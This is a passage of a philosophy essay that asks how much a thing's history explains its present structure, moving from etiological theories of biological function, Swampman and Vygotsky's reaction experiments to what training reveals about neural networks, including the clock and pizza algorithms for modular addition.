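The discovery supported Darwin's view of what the spur does, but it didn't settle how the spur evolved. The Duke of Argyll, who thought the orchid showed a creator's design, could expect the creator to have supplied a matching moth. Darwin thought the moth's tongue and the orchid's spur had each lengthened in response to the other. Moths with longer tongues got more nectar, and flowers with longer spurs made the moths push in far enough to pick up pollen. Some biologists have since suggested that the moths evolved long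 tongues first, perhaps to avoid spiders that hide in flowers, and that the orchid then adapted to the moths.

The moth's existence fits all of these accounts, so we need other evidence to choose between them. In 1988 the Swedish botanist Anders Nilsson reported that when he shortened the spurs of other orchids, insects removed less pollen. This supports Darwin's claim that flowers with short spurs are at a disadvantage, but not Argyll's account. It doesn't show whether long tongues or long spurs came first.

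### Questions for any developmental story

Before accepting a story about how something developed, we should ask whether anyone observed the stages, whether the story describes each stage in terms that applied at the time, and whether another story would fit the evidence equally well.

Dewey's story about the child and the candle does badly on all of these. He took the example from a textbook and reported no observations of children hesitating over lights. He also described the child as facing the question of what sort of bright light this is, which may be an adult's question. A simpler explanation of the hesitation may be that pleasant lights strengthened a tendency to reach, burns strengthened a tendency to pull back, and the two are now about equally strong.

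A psychologist could test these explanations by giving young children two lights of slightly different colours. Touching one plays a tune, and touching the other releases a harmless but unpleasant puff of air. If Dewey is right that children who hesitate are examining the light, those who look longer should make better choices. If they are only caught between two tendencies, looking longer shouldn't help.

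## Features that depend on history by definition

Sunburn, like a scar, is defined partly by its history. A burn counts as sunburn only if the sun caused it, even though a burn from a sunlamp can look exactly the same, down to the swollen vessels and dying cells.

Someone who wants to keep history out of analysis can easily concede that a burn is a sunburn only if the sun caused it. A doctor who called it a "mild burn" would treat it the same way, so the doctor doesn't need the cause that the word "sunburn" adds. Some philosophers make the bolder claim that what a body part is for, and what a thought is about, also depend on history by definition. If so, someone could know everything about the present state of a woman's body and still not know what her heart is for or what she is thinking about.

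### What a heart is for

Biologists say that the heart's function is to pump blood and that its thumping noise is a side effect, even though the noise is useful to a doctor with a stethoscope. *Function and Teleology* uses this example to introduce the etiological theory, on which a part's function is the effect that explains why the part is there. For example, carmakers fit windscreen wipers because wipers clear water, so clearing water is their function.

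The theory goes back to a 1973 article by Larry Wright, which, according to Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, decisively changed the direction of the debate. On Wright's definition, the function of X is to do Z if:

- X is there because it does Z, and
- Z is a consequence of X's being there.

Christopher Boorse found a counterexample in 1976. A scientist notices a leak in a hose full of chlorine, but breathes the gas and passes out before he can fix it. The leak is still there because it releases gas, and the gas escapes because the leak is there. Yet nobody thinks that releasing gas is the leak's function.

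In *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), Ruth Millikan excluded such cases by requiring copying. Roughly, a part has a function if it is a copy of earlier parts and exists because those earlier parts had a certain effect. The leak isn't a copy of anything. Millikan later wrote that what needed defending was less the detail of her definition than its general plan, which makes a part's function depend on its history instead of its present properties or dispositions. Karen Neander, in *Functions as Selected Effects* (1991), tied the definition to natural selection, so that a trait's proper function is the effect for which selection favoured it. For the heart, the reasoning runs:

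1. Some of our remote ancestors had hearts that moved blood better than their rivals' hearts did.
2. Better circulation helped those animals survive and have more young, who inherited the tendency to grow such hearts.
3. Their hearts also made a noise, but the noise did nothing to help them have young.
4. Animals today therefore have hearts because past hearts pumped, so pumping is the heart's function and making a noise is not.

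One objection is that William Harvey, who lectured on the circulation of the blood in 1616, knew what the heart was for without knowing anything about natural selection. Millikan can answer that she is offering a theory of what functions are, as chemists did when they found that water is H₂O, which people had not needed to know to talk about water. Neander, who was analysing the concept of function that biologists use today, answers instead that Harvey may have had a different concept, just as early chemists meant something different by "element".

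### Hearts that can't pump

The best argument for the etiological theory concerns malfunction. In some newborn babies, the left side of the heart is too small to push blood around the body. Everyone agrees that this heart is failing to do its job. But on a causal-role account such as Cummins's, a part's function is what it contributes now to a capacity of the system that contains it. The baby's left ventricle contributes almost nothing to circulation, so circulating blood isn't its function, and its failure to do so isn't a malfunction. On the etiological theory, circulating blood is the ventricle's function because it is a copy of ventricles that did so, whether or not it can do so itself. Millikan argued that theories of function without history can't explain malfunction in parts like this one.

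A causal-role account also makes it hard to say that the heart's noise is only a side effect. If the system is a clinic and the capacity is diagnosing heart disease, then the noise contributes to that capacity and so has a causal-role function. Cummins could accept this, since on his account functions are always relative to some capacity that an investigator wants to explain. But then the account doesn't capture what biologists mean when they say that hearts are for pumping blood and not for making noise.

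Defenders of causal-role theories can say that a heart malfunctions if it does less than hearts typically do. But if a virus weakened nearly everyone's heart, a weak heart would be typical, and this test would not count it as malfunctioning. Comparing hearts over a longer period that includes the years before the epidemic could fix this, but it would make malfunction depend on history. Garson (2018), in *There Are No Ahistorical Theories of Function*, argues that all the mainstream rivals of the etiological theory rely on history in a similar way, whether or not their supporters notice.

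His argument shows that rival theories need some history, though not necessarily a history of natural selection. *Rethinking Functions* describes a rival view that ties functions to the regular contributions traits make to goals such as survival and reproduction. On that view, a baby's heart that doesn't pump is defective because a baby needs a heart that pumps, and a surgeon can see this without knowing about the baby's remote ancestors.

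In "Function Without Purpose" (1994), Ron Amundson and George Lauder defended causal roles by pointing to how anatomists work. Lauder studied how fish use the bones and muscles of their heads to suck in prey. An anatomist can record when each muscle contracts, measure how far it moves the jaw, and say what the muscle does in feeding without evidence about what selection favoured millions of years ago, which is often impossible to get. Amundson and Lauder also argued that anatomists don't need etiological functions to recognise a deformed heart as a heart, because they can recognise it by its structure and its relation to the same organ in other animals.

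This is right about anatomy, but it doesn't fully answer the argument from malfunction. We can know that an organ is a heart without knowing that it ought to pump. And when anatomists say that an organ is the same in two species, they usually mean that both species inherited it from a common ancestor, which is also a fact about history. This suggests that biologists use the word "function" in two ways. They can describe what a part does without referring to its past, but they also use the word for what a part is supposed to do. The etiological theory is one good account of this second use, though not the only one.

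The theory also needs a rule for which past selection counts. Kiwis have tiny wings and can't fly, but their ancestors could. If any past selection were enough, a kiwi's wings would still have the function of flight, and every kiwi's wings would be defective. In "A Modern History Theory of Functions" (1994), Peter Godfrey-Smith proposed that a trait's functions are the effects that explain why selection has maintained it in the recent past. On this account, kiwi wings have lost the function of flight, and feathers can gain it even if they first kept dinosaurs warm. The proposal doesn't define "recent" precisely, and it has trouble with traits that haven't varied lately, because selection can only act on variation.

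### Swampman

Many philosophers want a theory of function because they hope it will help explain what thoughts are about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes theories in which the content of a mental representation depends at least partly on functions. Combined with the etiological theory of function, these theories imply that content depends on history.

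The etiological theory might help explain how an animal can be mistaken. When a fly goes past, cells in a frog's visual system become active and the frog snaps. A small black pellet flicked past the frog activates the same cells. If their activity meant whatever causes it, it would mean "fly or pellet", and the frog would be right both times. On the etiological theory, frogs have these cells because catching flies fed their ancestors, so snapping at a pellet is a mistake. Godfrey-Smith (1998), in *Semantics, teleological (teleosemantics)*, counts the ability to explain error as an advantage of these theories, but says they are controversial because they make an organism's present thoughts depend on its history.

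The theory doesn't determine exactly what the frog's cells represent. In the ponds where frogs evolved, nearly every small, dark, moving thing was a fly, and nearly every fly was food. Selection for detecting one was in practice selection for detecting all three, so the history alone is consistent with the cells representing flies, food, or small, dark, moving things.

Donald Davidson introduced a more dramatic problem, Swampman, in "Knowing One's Own Mind" (1987). Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp and destroys Davidson, who is standing nearby. By coincidence, it also rearranges the tree's molecules into an exact duplicate of him. Swampman walks out of the swamp, greets Davidson's friends in English, goes home and seems to write philosophy, and none of the friends can tell the difference.

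Davidson thought that Swampman doesn't recognise anyone, because he has never met anyone before, and doesn't mean "house" by the word "house", because he never learned it. Davidson's reasons were about learning, not evolution. On the etiological theory, Swampman's heart also has no function, because it isn't a copy of earlier hearts that selection favoured. So if it stops, he will die, but no part of him will have malfunctioned.

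Some supporters of the theory accept all this. David Papineau argued that a theory of content, like the theory that water is H₂O, can overrule our intuitions about strange cases. Fred Dretske tried to change the intuition by imagining a storm that assembles an exact duplicate of his Toyota from scrap. He said that the pointer on its dashboard doesn't represent how much petrol is in the tank, because nobody put it there to do that. Opponents reply that we have as much reason to credit Swampman with thoughts as we have for anyone else. If he says he wants tea and walks to the kettle, the best way to predict what he'll do next is to assume that he wants tea.

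Others look for a compromise. Lalor (1998), in *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, agrees that content depends on structures that persist for a reason that gives them a function, but argues that Swampman's states can soon meet this requirement. A state that guides him to food, for example, might persist because it keeps him fed. A forum post, *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, grants his thoughts meaning at once because they are "well-understood as being optimized" for matching the world, even though nothing actually optimised them. This avoids the counterexample but gives up the claim that actual history matters, because content now depends on what his present structure looks built to do.

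Swampman can't refute the etiological theory, because the theory's supporters can accept the result. But the same problem arises in ordinary biology. In Lenski's experiment, the first *E. coli* cell that could take in citrate when oxygen was present got food from it at once. On the etiological theory, the change in that cell's DNA had no function yet, and the copies in its descendants acquired one only after selection had favoured them. A microbiologist studying how the cells fed themselves would find the same mechanism in the first cell and in those descendants.

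### Whether selection explains one animal's traits

On the etiological theory, a heart is there because of what earlier hearts did. In *The Nature of Selection* (1984), Elliott Sober questioned how far selection can explain this. He imagined a classroom where every child reads at third-grade level because the school admits only children who can. The admission rule explains why the room contains only children who read at that level, but to explain why any one of them, say Sam, can do so, we need to know about Sam's lessons. Sober thought natural selection was like the admission rule. It explains why a population consists of animals with hearts that pump well, but any one animal has such a heart because it inherited certain genes and developed normally.

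Neander replied in 1988 that Sober had overlooked cumulative selection. Suppose a complex organ needs mutation A and then mutation B, B occurs in one birth in a million, and a population produces a million young each generation. If only 10 of them carry A, an animal with both mutations will be born about once in 100,000 generations. If selection spreads A to all of them, one will be born about once every generation. So selection makes some new organs much more likely to arise, as well as choosing among those that already exist.

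Sober accepted that selection can affect which traits arise, but still denied that it explains why a particular animal has its traits. Denis Walsh and Joel Pust later strengthened his argument. They argued that if selection had favoured something else, different animals would have mated and this animal would never have existed, so there is no situation in which selection went differently and the same animal had a different heart. Birch (2012), in *The negative view of natural selection*, objects that this makes the scope of a biological explanation depend on a metaphysical question, whether an animal could have come from different parents. He argues that the argument's test for explanatory relevance is flawed. Birch's objection is a good one, because explaining why polar bears are white should not require deciding whether a particular bear could have had different parents.

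The etiological theory can still be true if Sober is right. Its defenders can hold that hearts, as a type, are common because they pump, and that each heart has its function because it belongs to that type.

Training a neural network is more like teaching Sam than like admitting him to the school. Gradient descent changes the weights of one network step by step, so Sober's argument doesn't apply, and a training history can explain why that network has a feature. Dretske drew the same contrast between evolution and individual learning in *Explaining Behavior* (1988). He agreed with Sober about selection, but held that learning can explain why a state inside one animal causes the movements it does. If engineers train ten networks this way and release the best, their choice, like the admission rule, explains why the public gets a good network but not how that network became good.

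This makes training a better explanation of an individual's features than natural selection may be. But if functions require selection among competing variants, it is unclear that training provides any, because gradient descent doesn't try out several networks and keep the best. Garson has extended the etiological theory to cases such as connections in the brain, where some persist at the expense of others because of what they do, but showing that parts of a network compete in this way would take further argument. Other philosophers, including Nicholas Shea, think learning can give a state a function without such competition.

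### What a language model's states are about

The philosophers who have applied this theory most directly to language models are Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. They start from a puzzle about someone who knows no Chinese and tries to learn it from a dictionary that defines Chinese words only in Chinese. The learner can go from word to word forever without finding out what any of them refers to. A language model learns from text and represents each piece of it as a vector, which is a list of numbers. It may seem that its internal states could only ever be about patterns in text. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that some of them are about the world:

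1. An internal state is about something if it carries information about that thing, and if a history of learning or selection has given it the function of doing so.
2. The text that models learn from carries information about the world, because people who live in the world wrote it.
3. Predicting the next word isn't enough to give a state the right function, because the standard of success is whether the prediction matches the text.
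4. Companies also train most chatbots to give truthful answers, and whether an answer is true depends on the world.
5. So some states in these chatbots have acquired the function of carrying information about the world, and when they lead to a false answer, they misrepresent it.

They defend the second step by pointing out that most people have never been near enriched uranium but can still think about it because they have heard or read about it. The fourth step relies on reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rank several of a language model's answers to the same question, and engineers train a second network to predict the rankings. They then adjust the model so that its answers get better scores from the second network.

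Coelho Mollo and Millière are less sure about models that have only learned to predict text. Othello-GPT learned from written records of moves in the board game Othello, and researchers found that it keeps track of the board. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that tracking the board may have become one of its functions, because that helps it predict legal moves. Their argument also implies that a model that learned only to match pictures with captions may have no states about the world, while a chatbot that has never processed a picture has some. By the same reasoning, attaching a language model to a robot makes no difference to whether the model has such states, unless the robot's successes and failures go on to change the model.

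In 2023 Coelho Mollo and Millière said it was unclear whether training counts as selection, but that learning might be enough. In a post about the 2026 version of their paper, they describe the requirement as a history of selection and include training as one kind. They say that states that help a model give true answers persist through training because those states carry information that matters to success. This brings the account closer to Godfrey-Smith's theory of functions, but it does not resolve the difficulty about competing variants.

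The most damaging objection concerns the fourth step. People who rank answers reward what they believe. Many people wrongly think that goldfish remember things for only a few seconds, and if the people ranking the answers think so too, training will favour the false answer. A state that tracks the facts earns the same reward as one that tracks people's beliefs when those beliefs are true, but does not earn it when they are false. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World*, a paper for a 2026 machine-learning conference, concludes that a model that has only learned to predict text represents which words occur together, and that further training redirects its states towards human beliefs, not towards the world. Similarly, Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, objects that the etiological approach loses its force for systems that training has selected for linguistic adequacy.

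This is the frog problem again, with beliefs in place of pellets, and it seriously weakens the claim that such training gives a model the function of telling the truth. It does less damage to the claim that a model's states can be about goldfish at all, since a pupil whose teacher is wrong about goldfish still has a false belief about goldfish, not a true belief about the teacher. The comparison is limited, though, because a pupil can also look at a goldfish, and has eyes and a brain that evolution shaped for finding out about the world. The argument works better when the reward doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, as when a computer runs a program the model wrote and checks whether the output is correct.

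*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) raises a different objection. Coelho Mollo and Millière explicitly avoid claiming that models understand anything, so it isn't clear what they gain by showing that a model's states refer to the world. They could reply that cells in the visual cortex represent edges without understanding them, and that we still need to know what the cells represent to explain how an animal sees. A reader of their 2026 post pointed out that engineers also tune simple industrial controllers for successful behaviour, so a controller's states might qualify as well. This does follow from the theory, so even a very simple system can have content in this sense.

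Other historical theories appeal to the history of the words rather than the history of the network. Grindrod (2024) argues that we should ask whether a model's words have meaning as language, not whether its internal states have the content that thoughts do, and applies Millikan's theory to the words. Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots*, uses Saul Kripke's account of names, on which "Aristotle" refers to Aristotle because each speaker picked up the name from an earlier one, in a chain that leads back to people who knew him. Koch argues that a language model can join the chain through its training text. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names* denies that ChatGPT does so, but holds that its sentences can still be true or false because its designers intended them to be. If either is right, a chatbot's sentence containing the name "Aristotle" can be about Aristotle whatever its internal states represent.

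### Two networks with the same weights

Anyone with a file of weights can copy it, so identical networks are common. On Millikan's definition, a copy can inherit the functions of the original, so an ordinary copy is not a Swampman. To make a Swampman, someone would have to pick weights at random and happen to match a particular trained network. Even for a network with only 1,000 weights of 16 bits each, the chance is one in 2¹⁶⁰⁰⁰.

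A more realistic case needs no coincidence. Suppose engineers copy a network that has only learned to predict text, then train the copy by asking it questions about geography and rewarding true answers. The copy answers every question correctly every time. In some common training methods, the weights change only if some answers to a question earn more reward than others, so here they stay the same. The two networks are still identical, but states in the copy have now survived a test that would have changed them if they had led to false answers. On the 2026 version of the argument, this seems to be enough to give those states content about the world. The objection that training has to change a state to give it a function would also count against Godfrey-Smith's theory, since selection today mostly keeps hearts as they are.

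Suppose a confusing question leads both networks to answer that Sydney is the capital of Australia. The sentence is false whichever network produced it. But on the etiological theory, a state in the copy may misrepresent Australia, while the same state in the original is at most a poor prediction about text. This difference in content can't help anyone predict what the networks will do, because their present states are identical and determine the probability of every answer to every question, whatever their histories.

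Dretske could reply that content is meant to explain why a system has its structure, not to predict its behaviour. That reply works for a network whose weights changed because it gave false answers. It works less well here, because the extra training explains at most why the copy's weights stayed the same. For someone who wants to know how these two networks work, the difference between them matters no more than whether a burn came from the sun or a sunlamp.

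Even where history fixes what a part is for, it doesn't reveal how the part works. A fish's heart has two main chambers and a human heart has four, but both have the function of pumping blood. Harvey learned how hearts pump blood by cutting open living animals, tying off blood vessels and estimating how much blood each beat moved. Similarly, Coelho Mollo and Millière expect a theory of content for networks to identify the states that carry the content and help predict what happens when someone changes them. They also suspect that some of these contents may be "alien", because training could lead a model to track features of the world for which people have no concepts. A record of rewards for true answers wouldn't show what those features are, so researchers would have to look for them inside the network.

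## History as evidence about present structure

Harvey had to cut animals open to learn how hearts work, but knowing a thing's history may help an investigator decide where to look. The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky thought history was much more important than that. He held that practice hides how human behaviour works, and that psychologists can uncover this only by tracing the behaviour back to its beginning.

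### Fossilized behaviour

Vygotsky compared automatic behaviour to a fossil in *Analysis of Higher Mental Functions*. Someone who has done something thousands of times does it quickly and without thinking, and the performance no longer shows how it developed. A version of this argument became the chapter on method in *Mind in Society* (1978), which American editors compiled from his writings long after his death.

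Vygotsky took one of his examples from Titchener's work on attention. A loud bang catches people's attention whether they like it or not, while a dull textbook takes effort. A reader who becomes absorbed in it no longer has to try, and Titchener described this last stage as a return to the first. Vygotsky thought the first and last stages only looked alike. In *Mind in Society*, he made the same claim about memory. Small children remember things directly, older ones use reminders such as a knotted string, and later they seem to manage without reminders again. Vygotsky thought they had moved the reminders inside their heads, although it looks as if their early memory has simply improved.

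His main case was the choice reaction. In a simple reaction, a person presses a key when a light comes on. In a choice reaction, different lights call for different keys. Early experimental psychologists assumed that a choice reaction was a simple reaction with extra steps added, so they could time the extra steps by subtraction:

time to choose = choice-reaction time − simple-reaction time − time to tell the lights apart

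For example, if a choice reaction takes 330 milliseconds, a simple reaction takes 200 and telling the lights apart takes 50, then choosing takes 80. But Titchener reported that a well-prepared person can make a choice reaction as fast as a simple one, which leaves no time for choosing. The German psychologist Narziss Ach pointed out that some researchers had obtained negative times.

Vygotsky thought researchers studying reactions began measuring too late. Titchener advised them to discard the first two trials of each series, and others discarded whole early sessions. People were still working out how to do the task in those trials, so Vygotsky said the researchers were studying the reaction post mortem, after it had already formed.

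In his own experiments, he kept the early trials and made the task harder. People had to respond to each of five or more signals with a different finger, without practicing first. Those who got stuck asked the experimenter what to do or tried to recall the instructions, so he concluded that the difficulty was remembering which finger went with which signal.

He then asked a child of two and a half to raise the right hand for a pencil and the left for a watch. The child learned this at once, but sometimes hesitated, or half-raised a hand and waited for the experimenter to confirm the choice. The experimenters put a sheet of paper on the child's right as a reminder of the pencil, and a thermometer on the left as a reminder of the watch. The child now made no mistakes, and looked from the pencil to the paper before raising the right hand. The child could use these reminders when an adult explained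 them or hinted at the connection, but didn't discover the connection alone.

Older children rested their fingers on the keys of a toy piano and responded to words, drawings or coloured lights. Most couldn't memorise the instructions, so they placed picture cards by the keys as reminders. They responded in two stages, finding the right card and then pressing the key next to it. Elsewhere, Vygotsky (1931) contrasted this with a task in which children had to pick out a visible feature of the signals. Pointing at the feature helped in that task because the children's difficulty was with attention.

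These experiments show that people can learn the same response in at least two ways, by linking the signal directly to the movement or by using a reminder, and that making a task harder can reveal the difference. But Vygotsky described the results only in general terms, and he didn't report checking whether the children still used the reminder once they had become fast. He also said that a reaction tends to turn into a simple reflex with repetition. If so, a practised person may no longer use the reminder, and the early stages would show something that practice has removed rather than hidden.

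Vygotsky claimed that explaining a thing means explaining its real genesis. In *Genesis of Higher Mental Functions* (1931), he adopted G. Stanley Hall's view that psychology places genetic explanation above logical explanation. One problem is that he used "genetic" both for a behaviour's origin and for the hidden causes that produce it now. His example of a whale, which looks like a fish but is closer by nature to a cow, fits both senses: its ancestors lived on land, and it now breathes with lungs. Anyone can find the lungs by dissecting a whale, without knowing about its ancestors.

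### Testing an attic floor

Vygotsky took from Lewin the distinction between how a behaviour looks and what causes it, but Lewin trusted histories less as evidence than Vygotsky did. In "Defining the 'Field at a Given Time'" (1943), where he restated the principle of contemporaneity, Lewin compared two ways to learn about a present state. One is to infer it from the past, as a doctor does when taking a patient's history. The other is to test it now.

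Lewin imagined wanting to know whether an attic floor will bear a certain weight. He might learn that the builders used good materials ten years ago and that the architect was dependable. If he found the blueprints, he could calculate the floor's strength. But the workmen may not have followed the blueprints, insects may have weakened the wood, or someone may have rebuilt part of the house. He could avoid these doubts by testing the floor.

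Lewin preferred tests because an inference from history has more ways to go wrong. It requires an accurate account of the past state and evidence that nothing unknown has interfered since. Wood also changes with age, so even if nothing has disturbed the floor, the inference requires knowing the laws of that change. Lewin said that a test's reliability depends on its quality and on how carefully it is carried out. But he noted that doctors, engineers, physicists and biologists all prefer tests when they can get them, and he thought that psychologists, especially psychoanalysts, relied too much on histories.

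This is good advice when a good test is available. Walking across an attic shows that the floor will hold one person today, but not whether it will hold a full water tank. Loading the floor until it breaks would answer that question but destroy the floor, so a calculation from the blueprints may be better than either test.

A history can help decide what to test, although Lewin also treated the two methods as alternatives. If a neighbour remembers that the roof once leaked in the north corner, a surveyor can push a screwdriver into the joists there to see if they are soft. The neighbour's story doesn't show that the floor is weak, because the wood may have dried out before it rotted, but the surveyor can use it to decide which joists to check first.

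Vygotsky followed Lewin's advice more closely in his experiments than his own claims about genesis suggest, because he watched children as they built up a response. This was a good test of how those children were doing the task that day. To apply the results to a practised adult, though, he would need evidence that the adult had learned the same way and that practice hadn't changed the process since.

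### The recurrent laryngeal nerve

The recurrent laryngeal nerve is the best-known biological structure that makes sense only in light of its history. It controls most of the muscles of the larynx, or voice box, and it branches from the vagus nerve, which runs from the brain down the neck and into the chest. On the left side of the body, it leaves the vagus in the chest, loops under the aorta, the main artery from the heart, and runs back up the neck to the larynx. On the right, it makes a shorter loop under the artery that supplies the arm. In a giraffe, the detour on the left is several metres long.

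In fish, branches of the vagus nerve pass behind a series of arteries on their way to the gills. The route is short because fish have no neck and their hearts are close to their gills. Mammal embryos form a similar series of arteries, and the nerve to the larynx passes behind the last of them. As the embryo grows, its heart and the nearby arteries move down into the chest, and the nerve lengthens to stay connected. Natural selection could easily produce a slightly longer nerve each time necks became slightly longer. Moving the nerve to the other side of the artery would have required a different pattern of growth in the embryo.

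A variation found in fewer than one person in a hundred supports this account. In these people, the artery to the right arm starts from an unusual place on the aorta and doesn't pull the nerve down, so the right nerve usually runs almost straight to the larynx.

In the second century, when nobody knew this history, the Greek physician Galen worked out what the nerve does. He showed audiences that cutting or tying off the nerve on both sides silences a squealing pig. He also followed the nerve down into the chest and back up, and explained the loop by comparing it to a pulley. He was right about the nerve's route and its effect on the voice, but wrong about the reason for the detour.

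Someone who knew only the ancestry and the embryology could have corrected Galen about the detour, but could not have predicted everything dissection could reveal. For example, one muscle of the larynx, the cricothyroid, is supplied by a different branch of the vagus, which takes a direct route. The recurrent nerve also sends small branches to the windpipe and the gullet on its way up. A surgeon removing a thyroid gland still has to find the nerve in each patient, because damaging it can cause hoarseness and a few people have a right nerve that doesn't loop.

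### Weighing a history against a test

Surgeons trust what they see in a patient over what embryology leads them to expect, but the expectation can still be useful. Probability theory shows how to combine it with what they observe.

Suppose a woman learned as a child to press a particular piano key for each of several words, using picture cards as reminders. She now does it instantly without the cards. Under mechanism A, each word still brings the picture to mind, and the picture leads her to the key. Under mechanism B, the word leads her straight to the key. Suppose that, given how she learned, A is three times as probable as B.

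A psychologist tests this by briefly showing her the old picture just before each word. If she still uses the pictures, this should make her faster, but it doesn't. Suppose the test gives this result for 80% of people who use mechanism B and for only 4% of those who use A. The result then favours B by 20 to 1. The odds of A to B after the test are

(3 / 1) × (4 / 80) = 3 / 20

The probability of A is therefore 3/23, or about 13%. This calculation assumes that A and B are the only possibilities, and that the mechanism she uses now screens off her history.

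Her history still affects the answer. If A and B had been equally probable at the start, the same result would have left A with a probability of 1/21, or about 5%. A history can also be better evidence than a test if the test is weak enough. If the result had favoured B by only 2 to 1, the odds would have been 3 to 2 for A, a probability of 60%.

The psychologist can also run another test, whereas further questions about the woman's childhood might add nothing. If a test with different possible sources of error also favours B by 20 to 1, the odds of A fall to 3 to 400, or less than 1%. But her history has already helped in a way the calculation leaves out, because a psychologist who had never heard of the cards wouldn't have known which pictures to show her.

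### When a history is informative

Lewin allowed that a history is sometimes a better guide to a present state than a test. In a footnote, he said that an experimenter can probably judge an animal's hunger better by the time since it last ate than by a physiological or psychological test, but only if nothing from outside interferes and the animals do the same amount of work in the meantime.

These restrictions suggest that a history is informative when it meets three conditions. First, the known events could have led to only a few present states. An active animal that has eaten nothing for a day, for example, will almost certainly be hungry. Second, the record is complete, so the experimenter can rule out that a keeper fed the animal. Third, nothing has since erased the differences that the history produced. If one animal ate an hour ago and another ate yesterday, a large meal for both would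 erase the difference in their hunger.

The history of the laryngeal nerve is better evidence about present structure than the history of mental addition. If an artery moves into the chest with a nerve caught behind it, and the nerve stays attached at both ends, the nerve has to form a loop. But an adult who added by counting as a child might now either count or remember the answers. Even for the nerve, a surgeon can't infer from how human embryos usually develop whether a particular patient's artery grew in the usual place.

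In *Reconstructing the Past* (1988), a book about how biologists infer family trees, Sober argued that whether we can learn about the past depends on the processes that connect it to the present. A process that leads from different beginnings to different outcomes preserves evidence of where it began, while one that leads from many beginnings to the same outcome destroys that evidence. For example, a marble released anywhere in a bowl settles at the bottom.

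The same convergence makes a history less useful as evidence about the present. If two beginnings give an outcome the same probability, we can't infer from the outcome which one occurred, and knowing which one occurred doesn't help us predict the outcome.

Information can also fade gradually. Suppose a fiddle tune has two versions and is passed down a line of players, each pupil teaching the next. Each pupil learns the teacher's version 90% of the time and the other version 10% of the time. The tenth pupil's chance of playing version 1 is about 55% if the first teacher played version 1, and 45% if the first teacher played version 2. For the thirtieth pupil, it is almost exactly 50% either way. Knowing what the first teacher played is then almost no help in predicting what the thirtieth pupil plays, but someone who knows what the twenty-ninth played can still be right 90% of the time.

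Change may also erase some traces of a thing's history and leave others. Dolphins and sharks both have streamlined bodies because that shape helps them swim fast, so the shape is weak evidence of their ancestry. But a dolphin beats its tail up and down, while a shark beats its tail from side to side. Dolphins descend from land mammals, whose backs bend up and down when they gallop. Knowing this could have helped a biologist predict how a dolphin's spine bends, but it would have been little help in predicting the dolphin's streamlined shape.

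## What training leaves open about a trained network

A trained network's past affects its output only through its present state, and anyone can check this. The output depends on the network's architecture, its weights, the input (including the conversation so far) and, if the program picks at random among likely words, the random numbers it uses. If an engineer copies all of this to another machine, the copy gives the same answer, apart from occasional differences in how the hardware rounds numbers. This holds even if someone has deleted every record of the training, because the training history affects the output only through the weights.

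Training can still be good evidence about how a network works, but only if the training could have produced few mechanisms. Most people know only a short description of a model's training, such as "it learned to predict the next word" or "its makers rewarded it for winning", and that is rarely enough to narrow down the mechanism. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) report in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that people often look inside networks because many algorithms can perform the same task, and a model's success doesn't show which one it uses.

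### Two ways to add on a clock face

Researchers can study this best on tasks simple enough to analyse completely. One such task is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 (mod 12). In "Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability" (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, to add this way with 113 numbers instead of 12. They concluded that the network had arranged the numbers around circles and added them by adding their angles.

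On a clock face, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The angles add up to 390°, which is the same as 30°, where 1 is. A network can store each number as the cosine and sine of its angle, so 10 becomes (0.5, −0.87) and 3 becomes (0, 1). It can then add the angles by multiplying these coordinates:

cos(300° + 90°) = 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87

sin(300° + 90°) = (−0.87) × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

The point (0.87, 0.5) is at 30°, so the answer is 1.

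Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, called this method the clock and described another, the pizza, which doesn't require multiplying the two inputs together. It takes the point halfway between the two numbers. For 10 and 3, that point is (0.25, 0.07), at an angle of 15°. The halfway point always lies at half the angle of the sum or directly opposite, so doubling its angle gives the right answer either way. Here the result is 30°, which again corresponds to 1.

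The two methods differ in how strongly they favour the right answer. If *w* is the angle between neighbouring numbers (30° on a clock face), they score each candidate answer *c* as follows:

clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The clock gives the right answer a score of 1 for every sum. The pizza gives it 0.97 for 0 + 1 but only 0.26 for 10 + 3, because 10 and 3 are far apart on the circle and the point halfway between them is close to the centre. For 10 + 4, the halfway point is the centre, so every answer scores 0.

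A network can make up for this by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that numbers on opposite sides of one circle are closer together on another. Zhong and colleagues trained networks to add modulo 59. A pizza network got 32.8% of the sums right when they left it only one of its circles, and 91.4% when they left it three. A network they classified as a clock got every sum right with three circles.

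Both networks had the same task but differed in attention, the part of a transformer that controls how much each position in the input draws on the others. In an ordinary transformer, attention varies with the input, which gives the network a way to multiply. Zhong and colleagues held attention constant in some networks and let it vary partly or fully in others. Networks with little variable attention tended to look like pizzas, and those with a lot tended to look like clocks. The change from one to the other was fairly sharp, and wider networks needed more variable attention before it happened.

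Training on modular addition doesn't always produce a circular arrangement of the numbers, although *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls the circles a robust regularity across studies of the task. Only about a third of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained to perfect accuracy met their test for one. In others, the numbers lay along lines or more complicated curves.

### Whether they are really one algorithm

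McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, replied that clocks and pizzas are two versions of the same algorithm. They compared it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, several numbers from 0 to 90 leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and several leave a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, but only the number 10 does both.

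On their account, the neurons that share a circle narrow the answer to numbers close together on it. Numbers that are neighbours on one circle are mostly far apart on the others, so combining the circles makes one answer stand out clearly. The match with the theorem is only approximate, because 59 is prime and can't be split into smaller factors. They found this pattern in networks of several designs and depths, and the number of circles grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of possible answers.

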